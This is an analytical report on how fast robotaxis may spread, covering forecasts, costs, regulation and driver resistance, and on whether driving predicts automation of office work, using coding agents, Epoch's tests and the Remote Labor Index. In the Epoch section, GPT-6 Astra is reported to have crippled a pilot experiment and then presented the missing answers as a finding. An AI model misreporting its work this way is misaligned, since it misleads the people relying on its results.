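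Forecasts of the world robotaxi fleet in 2035 differ by a factor of almost nine. Goldman Sachs' *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) gives the highest. The lowest is the bottom of the range that the IEA cites from the consulting firm BCG. Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* (2026) gives a forecast in between, as does the market research firm Berg Insight, cited in Malinga's *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn* (2026). The last column shows the annual growth needed to reach each forecast from about 7,000 cars in 2025.

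| Forecaster | World fleet | Year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, low end | 700,000 | 2035 | 58% |
| Berg Insight | 1.53 million | 2036 | 63% |
| Morgan Stanley | 2.5 million | 2035 | 80% |
| BCG, high end | 3 million | 2035 | 83% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6 million | 2035 | 96% |

So the disagreement is about whether the fleet will grow by a little over half or nearly double each year for ten years. Over that time, small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in fleet size, and nobody can know the rate for 2033. S&P Global Mobility's sales forecast fits the lower half of the table. S&P expects yearly robotaxi sales to rise from under 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035, still less than 1% of all light vehicles sold. If sales grew at a constant rate between those years, companies would have bought about 1.5 million robotaxis in total, a quarter of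 the fleet Goldman forecasts.

Forecasts for the United States cover a narrower range. Chang and colleagues at Goldman expect a little over 200,000 US robotaxis in 2035, fewer than the 350,000 in BCG's base scenario, although Goldman's worldwide forecast is the highest. Most of the robotaxis Goldman forecasts are outside the United States, including 3.1 million in China, where it expects them to have 36% of the ride-sharing market, according to the Miami Herald.

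BCG's US figure is hard to reconcile with its own statement that operators add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. At that rate, a city would gain at most 3,000 cars in ten years, so a fleet of 350,000 would need well over 100 cities, all starting now. But the rate is already too low for the largest markets. Waymo had more than 900 cars in Los Angeles 22 months after it opened the service to everyone there. BCG also expects expansion to speed up, though it estimates that covering 80% of the target area in a typical US city takes six to ten years at current rates.

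### How long a tenth of US rides would take

S&P Global projects that driverless cars will provide about 10% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030 and as many trips as human drivers around 2041, according to Quartz.

Lyft's ride count implied 53 to 64 million US ride-hailing trips a week in 2024. With ordinary taxis and two years of growth, the total in 2026 is perhaps 67 million a week, or 3.5 billion a year. Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides in mid-2026 were then 0.75% of the market. A tenth of it would be 6.7 million rides a week, 13.4 times as many. If driverless rides grow by a fraction *g* each year, the number of years *t* this takes follows from:

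500,000 × (1 + *g*)^*t* = 6,700,000, so *t* = ln(13.4) / ln(1 + *g*)

| Yearly growth in driverless rides | Years to 10%, if total rides stay flat | Years to 10%, if total rides grow 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| 25% | 11.6 | 14.9 |

If driverless taxi rides double every year, they will reach a tenth of the market in early 2030. If they grow 50% a year, they will get there in late 2032. S&P Global projects that they will get there by the end of 2030, which would take growth of about 78% a year. Waymo doubled its weekly rides in the eleven months to March 2026, but its rides in California, its largest state, grew only 50% in the year to September. Other companies would have to supply some of the growth to meet S&P Global's date. Tesla might, since its 500 to 1,100 Cybercabs in Texas would already add between 80,000 and 180,000 rides a week if they were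 as busy as Waymo's California cars.

Serving a tenth of the US market would take about 40,000 driverless cars at California's rate of 166 rides per car per week. Those cars would do the work of roughly 84,000 full-time drivers, or twice as many who drive 20 hours a week. The losses would also be concentrated in a few places. Chang and colleagues report that Uber gets around 30% of its US bookings from its 20 largest markets. If all the driverless rides were in those markets, a tenth of the national total would be about a third of the rides there. Waymo already has about that share in San Francisco, which YipitData put at roughly 30% in early 2026.

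San Francisco is also a reason to be cautious about extrapolating. YipitData estimated Waymo's share there at about 27% in spring 2025. Waymo's national fleet doubled in less than a year, but its share in San Francisco, its most established market, rose by only about three points, assuming the two share figures cover the same area. If Waymo's share levels off at around a third in each city, most of its growth will have to come from new cities, where it starts with a few dozen cars.

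S&P Global itself seems to expect growth to slow. If the ratio of driverless to human rides kept growing at the pace needed to reach 10% by the end of 2030, the two would be equal in about 2034, seven years before the date S&P Global forecasts.

Even if robotaxis provide half of all rides in 2041, there might not be fewer human drivers than now. If total demand grew 5% a year for 15 years, it would reach about 139 million rides a week, and people would drive about 70 million of them, slightly more than they drive now. If demand stayed flat, human drivers would lose half their rides over the 15 years, or about 4.5% a year. The effect on drivers therefore depends as much on whether cheap driverless rides create new trips as on how many robotaxis there are.

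Chang and colleagues' forecasts also depend on how many robotaxi trips replace human-driven ones. In their base case, robotaxis take only 5% of US and Canadian ride-hailing bookings from human drivers by 2030, yet they expect robotaxis to earn $19 billion in the United States that year. Human-driven ride-hailing took in about $64 billion there in 2025, and 5% of that is about $3 billion. The base case therefore works only if most robotaxi revenue comes from trips that nobody would have taken with a human driver. Their worst case for Uber and Lyft assumes that every robotaxi trip replaces a human-driven one and that robotaxis win most bookings in the 20 largest cities, which raises the loss to 16%.

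The worst case looks closer to the truth for now. Waymo has charged more than Uber and Lyft in San Francisco, and higher fares seem unlikely to attract many people who were not already taking rides. Some passengers are tourists trying the car once, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, but that demand will fade as the cars become familiar. New trips should matter more if fares fall.

### What a driverless ride costs

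Most of the fast projections assume that fares will fall a long way. S&P Global gives a median of $3.25 a mile for human-driven rides and expects robotaxis to cost over 60% less, or under $1.30. BCG forecasts 80 cents per kilometer ($1.29 a mile) in the United States by 2035, and Goldman Sachs expects operators' costs to drop below $1 a mile by then. But Goldman puts ordinary ride-hailing at just over $2 a mile, so a robotaxi at $1.30 a mile would save passengers about 35%, which might not be enough to change many people's habits.

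Most of the saving has to come from the driver's pay. Chang and colleagues estimate that US drivers kept about $30 billion of the $64 billion that passengers spent in 2025, after insurance and vehicle costs. If a passenger pays $2 for a mile, the driver's share is a little under a dollar. A robotaxi is cheaper than a human driver only if its extra costs per mile are below that amount.

The price of the car is no longer the main problem. If one of Waymo's newer cars costs $70,000 and lasts 400,000 miles, a lifetime that Chang and colleagues use in one scenario, it costs 17.5 cents for each mile it drives, or 34 cents for each mile with a passenger when nearly half of its miles are empty. Morgan Stanley expects the parts for a Chinese robotaxi to cost $35,000 to $40,000 in 2027 (Chen 2026, *China’s lower tech costs poised to accelerate global robotaxi market*), which would cut the cost of each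 mile with a passenger to about 18 cents. Remote staff cost little too. Goldman assumed one remote operator for every six cars in 2025 and one for every 26 by 2035. Waymo already had 43 cars for each agent on duty in February 2026, though some of those cars were probably parked.

The larger problem is spreading fixed costs over enough rides. BCG estimates that opening in a new US city costs $15 million to $30 million, mostly for software, connectivity and mapping, and takes up to two years. In some markets, operating costs still exceed $8 per kilometer, or about $13 a mile. BCG thinks an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars in 10 to 15 cities to break even, and expects that to take about seven years. Morgan Stanley is much more hopeful, expecting the industry to break even by 2028 as running costs fall about 20% in three years. A 20% cut would only bring $13 a mile down to a little over $10,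 so Morgan Stanley must think costs are already far lower.

Waymo's fleet grew from 3,000 cars in February 2026 to about 4,000 in November, an annual rate of about 47%. At that rate it would reach BCG's figure of 15,000 around early 2030. If it doubled every year instead, it would get there in late 2028, when Morgan Stanley expects the industry to break even.

Empty miles raise the cost of carrying passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the second, according to Hubbard. Miles driven with no ride assigned rose by half. A car that costs 50 cents a mile to run costs 85 cents per passenger mile when 41.1% of its miles are empty, and 96 cents when 47.9% are. The increase in empty miles alone therefore raised the cost per passenger mile by about 13% in one quarter. Human drivers also run empty for around 40% of their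 miles on most estimates, but Uber's drivers pay for those miles themselves, while Waymo has to pay for its own.

Hubbard offers three possible reasons, and we can't tell from the data which is right. Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, sent cars out to prepare new areas, or distributed them badly while they were only partly back on the freeways. The last two problems would be temporary. If the first reason is right, Waymo has run short of people willing to pay its present fares, and would have to cut fares to keep growing. BCG's survey suggests that this could happen, since only 30% to 35% of American and European consumers said they would use a robotaxi today. But people often say they won't use something until their friends do, and BCG expects the US figure to reach about 60% by around 2030.

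Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from these costs, arguing that robotaxis, human drivers and private cars will probably all last because they have different cost structures and offer different services. Demand for rides peaks on Friday nights and when it rains. A company that bought enough robotaxis for the peak would leave many of them idle on a Tuesday morning, whereas human drivers bring their own cars and go home when it is quiet. This is a good reason to expect some human driving to survive, but drivers would be left with the busiest hours and the places where robotaxis don't go, and would probably have much less steady work than they have now.

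### Trucks

Most US driving jobs are in trucks and delivery vans, so robotaxis alone can't make driving jobs disappear quickly. Goldman Sachs expects driverless trucks to become cheaper than human-driven ones in 2028. It puts their cost at $8.56 a mile in 2025, against $2.55 with a human driver, so the cost would have to fall by roughly 70% in three years. Equipping a truck now costs $125,000 to $150,000, but that is only part of the cost per mile. The trucks would also have to cover many more miles a year, which they can do because they don't need to stop overnight.

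Even on this forecast, trucking jobs disappear slowly. Chang and colleagues expect about 24,000 driverless trucks in the United States in 2030 and 161,000 in 2035. If each one did the work of three drivers, they would replace about 3% of today's 2.2 million heavy truck drivers by 2030 and a little over a fifth by 2035. Because the industry reports a shortage of drivers, Chang and colleagues expect many of these losses to come from not replacing older drivers who leave. That would hurt less than layoffs, but it would still close off one of the better-paid jobs open to people without a degree.

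### Where the law keeps a driver in the car

Governments may affect how fast driverless taxis spread more than costs do. In *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility*, a working paper for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, Lin, Dong and Tang (2025) compared Waymo in San Francisco with Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan, which had expanded faster and covered a larger area. They attribute the differences in fleet size, coverage and growth mainly to policy and business model rather than technology. Apollo Go benefited from China's national strategy, an entrepreneurial city government, coordinated infrastructure and a different business model, while Waymo had to satisfy several layers of government. A comparison of two cities cannot prove this, because the cars and the companies differed as well as the policies. But the finding is consistent with Waymo's expansion since its cars became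 safe enough, as they still run only where governments have allowed them.

No US federal law requires a human driver, according to Chang and colleagues. However, companies need federal approval for cars without standard controls such as a steering wheel, and can get it for only 2,500 vehicles a year. States make most of the rules. Texas has few requirements, California requires permits and regular reports, and some of the densest markets in the Northeast have not opened.

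Drivers can keep a market closed, as they have in Massachusetts. The governor's office planned to legalize driverless ride-hailing in an economic development bill, but dropped the provision in the spring of 2026 after the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state, objected (Wilkins 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the *Boston Globe*). The campaign continued in October, when drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge and groups warned a transportation committee about lost income and safety (Petersen 2026, *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*). Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Washington, D.C., have also protested against a bill that would allow driverless taxis (24.ae, *الروبوتاكسي.. صراع الوظائف*).

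In September, Sellers (2026) reported in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* that Uber had taken a union's side, and attributed this to competition with Waymo rather than concern for workers. That is plausible, because Uber is buying its own robotaxis but has far fewer than Waymo, and each year that a city stays closed to robotaxis gives Uber time to catch up.

New York City had no commercial rollout of driverless cars for its mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to stop, although the IWGB's London petition credits him with stopping one. State law has long required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul dropped a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City. Keeping the city closed to robotaxis does protect a lot of drivers, since its app drivers give more than 600,000 rides a day, around 6% or 7% of the national total.

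The petition is right, however, that the mayor and the head of Transport for London can refuse to allow driverless taxis in London. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a taxi-like automated service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The petition's safety case is weaker. It cites the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed in Arizona in 2018 by an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel. The GMB wants laws to protect drivers' jobs and earnings, and a fund for displaced workers paid for by a levy on the companies, rather than a ban. London's first automated taxi services began in September 2026 despite these objections.

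European Union law is less strict than AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* suggests when it reports that a safety driver must be on board. In 2022 the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles in small numbers, which Chang and colleagues describe as a clear path to commercial service. They add that Germany and France already allow driverless trucks in defined areas if a technical supervisor watches remotely. The bigger obstacle has been that companies must seek approval country by country, a process the EU plans to replace with a common testing scheme. Service is still tiny. The first European trial began in Zagreb in April 2026 with about ten cars.

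China also requires permits, and as in the United States, local governments issue most of them. Apollo Go is in 27 Chinese cities, according to AFP. Some of those cities' governments want the industry, as Wuhan's did, and can approve it much faster than a US state legislature that has to consider how 70,000 drivers will vote.

Drivers have resisted robotaxis most successfully in places like Massachusetts and New York, where companies needed a new law before they could start and there was no existing service to close. In California, Waymo and Cruise already had permits, and the state suspended Cruise's after a crash, not because drivers objected. Once hundreds of thousands of people ride each week, a ban would take away a service that voters use, so opponents probably have only a few years in each city to win.

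## The view that driving is a poor guide to other jobs

Several AI researchers and commentators argue that driving is a poor guide to other jobs because the conditions for automating them differ. For example, an accounting firm does not need a city's permission to install new software, and an accountant usually has time to correct the software's errors before a client sees them. If this argument is right, Marc Warner had no good reason in 2024 to treat late driverless cars as evidence that office workers were safe, and Waymo's rapid growth since then does not show that they are in danger. Among people who accept these differences, some expect office work to be automated faster than driving, and others expect people to keep doing it for longer.

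### Mistakes that someone can catch

Paul Christiano made the argument about reliability in 2023, when he settled his lost bets on driverless cars. He thought people were reading too much into one example when they concluded that reliability would hold AI back everywhere. Even for humans, he wrote, driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the most important part of the job is avoiding mistakes in rare dangerous moments. Software engineers, by contrast, write tests and think carefully about their code, and don't have to make a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them.

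He added that when exceptional moments do matter in other jobs, they are more often opportunities than risks. A program that proposes a hundred molecules, 99 of them useless, can be very valuable to a chemist if the lab can find the good one, but a taxi that failed that often would be too dangerous to ride in.

Karpathy disagrees about the software that companies rely on. He told Patel that the harm from one mistake in it, such as a leak of personal data, is "almost unbounded", whereas a car crash hurts only the people nearby. But he excluded much of what he calls vibe coding, in which a person accepts an AI's code without reading it closely. So he and Christiano disagree mostly about how much of the world's software is like a hospital's records system rather than a weekend project. Software companies can limit the damage by giving a new version to 1% of users first and withdrawing it if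 something breaks. That helps with most bugs but not with a leak, since nobody can take the data back.

By April 2026 Karpathy sounded closer to Christiano. In a talk that Dubach summarizes, Karpathy argued that AI first takes over work whose results people can check. He also said he was becoming a bottleneck because he still had to understand what his agents were building and why.

Christiano also conceded that one of the most important lessons of driving was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest. He expected the same gap throughout machine learning, and said he had underestimated it several times himself. On his account, other jobs also have a gap to close, but closing it may not take as long as it did for cars.

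### Seeing and reacting

Christiano thinks driving could be as hard for a machine as being an engineer, or harder, because evolution made humans excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly. People often assume AI should have learned to drive long before it could write software or do science, since almost any adult can learn to drive, but he thinks this may be backwards.

This idea is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the 1980s that computers could match adults on intelligence tests far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve those skills, while abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it and find it hard.

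Some recent results fit the paradox well. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it so that a computer can verify every step. Hardly any human mathematician could do that alone. But AI agents cannot yet transcribe music or playtest a video game in real time, tasks a skilled person can do quickly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

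The order of events fits the paradox less well. In 2004 Levy and Murnane grouped turning left across traffic with writing a legal brief, and computers learned the left turn first. Waymo carried the public without drivers five years before coding agents worked well enough for daily use. Lidar helped, because the car did not have to infer distances from images as a person does. Engineers can sometimes avoid a hard perception problem, so the paradox is a weak guide to when computers will learn a task.

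A lot of office work also depends on seeing, so it can't be cleanly separated from driving. Someone laying out a chart has to notice when it is too crowded, which AI models still often fail to do.

### Small computers and cheap copies

A car has to make decisions within a fraction of a second, so it can't wait for a distant data center. The driving software has to run on a computer in the car, which limits the software's size. Patel guessed that the networks in cars have tens of millions of parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Language models often have more than a thousand times as many.

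A car's computer has to stay small partly because of the electricity it uses. A Tesla driving chip from around 2019 drew about 36 watts, which over ten hours of driving uses less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. If that battery lasts about ten hours, ten times the computing power on similar chips would cut the car's range by about 6%, and a hundred times would cut it by about 40%. A company that wants a better office assistant can run a bigger model in a data center. For about a decade, using bigger models was the most dependable way to improve AI, and carmakers mostly couldn't do it.

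Karpathy granted most of this but pointed out that office AI also faces limits on speed, because companies have to supply computing power to a huge number of users at once. Anthropic's prices support his point, since its fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly but costs twice as much.

AI for digital work can also spread without new vehicles. Waymo has to buy more cars to give more rides, and open depots and train emergency workers in every new city. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it could offer the model to all its users at once. Karpathy accepted this difference too, and expected much faster adoption in purely digital work.

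But he told Patel that law, insurance and public opinion would matter in offices as well. Protesters in San Francisco had disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and he asked what the office equivalent would be. Some legal equivalents already exist. A US lender that turns down an applicant has to give specific reasons, and an outside auditor has to sign the audit report on a public company's accounts. AI can draft the reasons and the report, but the lender and the auditor are still liable for them, so they have to pay somebody to check the drafts.

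Governments can also stop software, sometimes faster than they can stop a car. In mid-2026, US export controls interrupted the Center for AI Safety's tests of an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Such an order affects every user it covers on the same day, while a city's robotaxi ban applies only within that city. But most office software needs no permission, so for now this obstacle is much smaller than the one Waymo faced.

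### Half a taxi driver and half an accountant

In *Who's Gonna Drive You Home?*, an essay from the University of Illinois's Gies College of Business, Brunner (2026) recalls taking his youngest son to get a driver's license a few years before the pandemic and telling him that his generation would be the last to need one. Brunner now thinks the last few percent of a job matter far more than their frequency suggests. In driving, anything short of near-total reliability puts lives at risk, whereas in most office work a company can get much of the value of AI while people still review and approve what it produces.

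A little algebra makes the difference clear. Suppose a person takes *h* hours to do a task, an AI's attempt is good enough with probability *p*, and checking the attempt takes *c* hours. If the person redoes every failed attempt from the beginning, the average time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

If a person checks the AI's work and redoes the failures, the AI saves time whenever its success rate is greater than the checking time divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a report that takes two hours to write and 20 minutes to check, the AI has to succeed more than one time in six. At a 50% success rate, the average report takes 80 minutes instead of 120. In a taxi, a safety driver has to watch the whole ride, so checking takes as long as driving and the AI can't save time at any success rate. That is why Waymo needed very high reliability, enough to remove the safety driver, before its first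 useful ride.

Brunner concludes that people will stay in office jobs longer than the early demonstrations suggest, because keeping them is often cheaper and safer than pushing for full automation. That is probably right about whole occupations, but it is less reassuring for individual workers. If AI saves a ten-person office a fifth of its hours, eight people can do the old workload. The employer might find more work for all ten, or it might not replace the next two who leave. Robotaxis took no work from drivers during the decade of testing, then replaced the driver completely on each trip they made. Office workers could start losing work much earlier in the technology's development, in small amounts that no one would record as automation.

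### Coding agents since October 2025

Programming is the best test so far of how quickly AI can move from demonstrations to real office work. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that agents "just don't work", judging them by the demanding standard of whether someone would hire one as an employee or an intern. He said they lacked lasting memory and the ability to operate a computer, among other things, and thought it would take about a decade to fix this. He gave no calculation for the estimate, saying that after some 15 years in the field, "it just feels like a decade to me."

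In November, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He called this the biggest change in roughly two decades of programming and suspected that at least a tenth of engineers were going through something similar. In a February post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". An agent had finished a project in 30 minutes that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, he said in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*.

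Willison dates the turning point to November 2025. His evidence includes the public coding record of Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, who had contributed code only occasionally for months before his contributions rose sharply in December. Willison thinks coding agents let people who are often interrupted write software again.

The startup Cognition demonstrated Devin, which it marketed as an AI software engineer, in March 2024. Coding agents took about 21 months to go from an impressive demonstration to daily use by people like Karpathy. Google's cars took ten years to go from their announcement in 2010 to driverless rides for the public in one part of greater Phoenix.

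That comparison overstates the agents' progress, however, because Karpathy still supervises them. He advises anyone whose code matters to watch them "like a hawk", since they make subtle conceptual errors, as a hasty junior developer might, and keep building on wrong assumptions. A supervised coding agent is closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi, and Tesla was selling driver assistance by 2015, only five years after Google's announcement. The economic difference between supervised agents and driver assistance is still large, because a driver using lane-keeping can't drive a second car, while Karpathy now gives tasks to several agents at once and reviews their work.

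He does not seem to have withdrawn the ten-year figure. He has reversed his verdict on coding agents, though he still says they need human direction, judgment and taste. Computer use, one item on his October list, has improved a great deal. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on the OSWorld 2.1 test of this skill, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

The research group Epoch AI has tested something close to his original standard by giving models its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026 the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment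 on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs gave no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November none of the six models tested, including those two, met the employee standard.

Epoch now partly automates one small task, making basic charts, and has dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. On this evidence, ten years was much too long an estimate for programming under supervision. It could still be right for an agent that can do an employee's whole job, though the recent pace of progress makes it look long there too.

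Christiano gave another reason not to apply the driving forecasts to AI in general. The insiders he knew had been skeptical about driverless cars but were optimistic about AI. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert, and the researchers he most respected thought that was too low. The insiders' views are modest evidence, since Brin and Urmson were insiders too, but Karpathy's experience since October 2025 points the same way.

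### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project well enough that a paying client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale Labs from real commissions in 23 fields, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web apps. The 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*).

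In one project, a client wants a 3D model of her engagement ring with a stone of a different cut. In another, a tree-care company needs a 60-second animated advertisement to go with a recorded voiceover. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has up to 24 hours to do the work. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

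The table shows the rise in scores. The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety and the November figures from Anthropic. The project counts are derived from the percentages.

| Reported | System | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
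| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 51 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The best agent went from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months, and more than half of that gain came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about ten weeks apart.

Even so, Fable 5.2 is far short of the first of Karpathy's nines. A taxi that completed 41% of its trips would be worthless, but an agent that completes 41% of freelance projects may already save clients money. The average project in the index cost about $600. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each one, and its 15.8% success rate saved an average of only $95 in freelancers' fees. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the saving is about $248. If it also spent $150, the client would have about $98 left to pay for checking,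 enough for nearly five hours at the freelancers' average rate of around $21 an hour. These figures are rough, since the agent may do best on the cheaper projects.

The Center also found that an agent's success rate was flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken the professionals longer, which suggests that errors don't accumulate in this work as they would in a long chain of steps that must all succeed. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9. One explanation is that an agent, unlike a car in traffic, can go back and fix its mistakes. In the July tests, each agent worked with a second one, a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the client's instructions and sent the work back for changes until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

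But checking the work is difficult, which counts against Christiano's argument. The Center tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting it to agree with people's verdicts on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model would have noticed, but opening it takes the right software and some skill. A client who hires a freelancer because she can't do the work herself may not be able to check it either.

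The index also covers only work that comes with clear instructions and is delivered as files. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest model is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer, but notes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs. A 41% automation rate on the index therefore does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs.

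### Radiologists

Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, are a harder case for people who dismiss the comparison with driving. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do the job much better. Brunner reports that the need for radiologists has risen since then, although many of them use AI. An American who started medical school in 2016 and chose radiology would have finished training in about 2025, in one of the better-paid medical specialties.

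Radiology software faces few of the obstacles that slowed driverless cars. The scans are already digital files, the program can run in a data center, a hospital can install it without buying a new vehicle, and a radiologist usually has minutes rather than a split second to look at a scan again. Anyone who thought these were the main obstacles to replacing workers with AI would have expected radiologists to be replaced long before taxi drivers.

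Radiology is like driving in that a mistake, such as a missed tumor, can kill. US law also slows automation, since companies generally need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration to sell software that reads scans, and a doctor signs the report and is legally responsible for it. Brunner also thinks people and AI often do best together. The software quickly points out anomalies, and the doctor catches what was missing from its training data.

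He also argues that because a radiologist with AI can read more scans in the same time, the price of a reading should fall and doctors should order more of them. How far this protects jobs depends on how much time AI saves and how many more scans doctors order. If AI cuts the time per scan by a third, hospitals need 50% more scans to keep the same number of radiologists busy.

More scans can create work for radiologists only while each additional scan still needs one. Cheaper robotaxi rides would also bring in new passengers, but they would ride without a driver. If regulators let software issue the report with no doctor involved, more scans would no longer create work for radiologists either.

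## The view that a driver's job is more than driving

A taxi driver also cleans the car, answers passengers' questions and deals with the police after a crash. Some researchers therefore think that driverless cars will eliminate less work than they appear to. They argue that when a machine takes over one task in an occupation, a company still has to decide whether to give the other tasks to other workers, leave them to the customer or drop them.

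How many jobs survive depends on why one person did all the tasks. A home care aide drives between clients, but they pay her for the care, so a self-driving car would save her time and leave her job intact. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, 11.7 million Americans drove to deliver a service or reach a work site in 2015, about three times the 3.8 million who drove as their main job. The department thought the larger group was more likely to benefit from the technology. A taxi driver, however, does many of her other tasks, such as cleaning, only because she is already in the car. Once nobody has to be there, a company can have one person at a depot clean many cars in a shift.

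### Who does the driver's other tasks

In *Shifting, Not Shrinking?* (2023), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston of George Washington University studied what happens to each of these tasks when a taxi has no driver. They took 11 rides in a public robotaxi service in the summer of 2022, two of them with a safety driver aboard. They then interviewed 13 experts on automated vehicles who together knew the operations of six companies.

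Kaplan and her co-authors used two earlier field studies for the work of human drivers. One researcher had interviewed 45 taxi workers and 15 Uber drivers in San Francisco, and another had spent 160 hours driving for a ride-hailing service. From all their material, Kaplan and her co-authors grouped the tasks into nine functions and recorded who performed each. They left out programming the app and training the driving software. The table summarizes their results.

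| Task | Ride-hailing | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Car |
| Cleaning, refueling or charging, start-up | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver and app | Remote worker and app |
| Dealing with breakdowns and crashes | Driver | Field support agent |
| Helping disabled passengers, settling arguments | Driver | Nobody |
| Monitoring the car from a distance | Nobody | Remote worker |
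| Matching cars to passengers, taking payment | App | App |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |

The car takes over one of a ride-hailing driver's five tasks, other workers take over three, and nobody does the fifth. Some of the tasks that pass to other workers also grow. Technicians must also start up the software and download the data each car has collected, and mechanics must maintain sensors and computers as well as brakes. Some companies work with community colleges to train mechanics for this.

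Remote workers have also taken over the safety reminders that drivers are supposed to give. One interviewee was riding with a woman so excited that she forgot her seat belt, and a remote worker told her the ride would not resume until she fastened it.

Kaplan and colleagues made no claim about how many jobs would disappear or be created. A list of tasks can't show the number of jobs, because cleaning is one item on the list whether there is one car to clean or a thousand. Some of the tasks may also be automated. One interviewee described companies that hoped to have cars drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash each night.

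### The work around a robotaxi fleet

Remote assistance is the best documented of the new jobs. Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. Hubbard calculates that this is about 4 times per 100 rides. The rate of assistance per mile held steady while empty driving increased, so Waymo needs remote staff for empty miles as well as for miles with passengers.

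About half of the roughly 70 remote agents Waymo has on duty at any time are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Of the seven companies Senator Markey's office questioned, only Waymo uses remote staff abroad. Its overseas agents need a local driver's license but not an American one, which the senator's office considers a safety risk. Waymo says a signal between the car and an agent takes about 150 milliseconds each way within the United States and 250 from abroad.

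A smaller American group, the Event Response Team, deals with police and tow trucks after a crash. Its members are the only remote staff who can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Filling one post day and night takes a little over four people working 40 hours a week. Keeping 70 agents on duty therefore takes about 300 employees, or one for every ten cars in Waymo's February fleet. About half of those jobs are in the Philippines.

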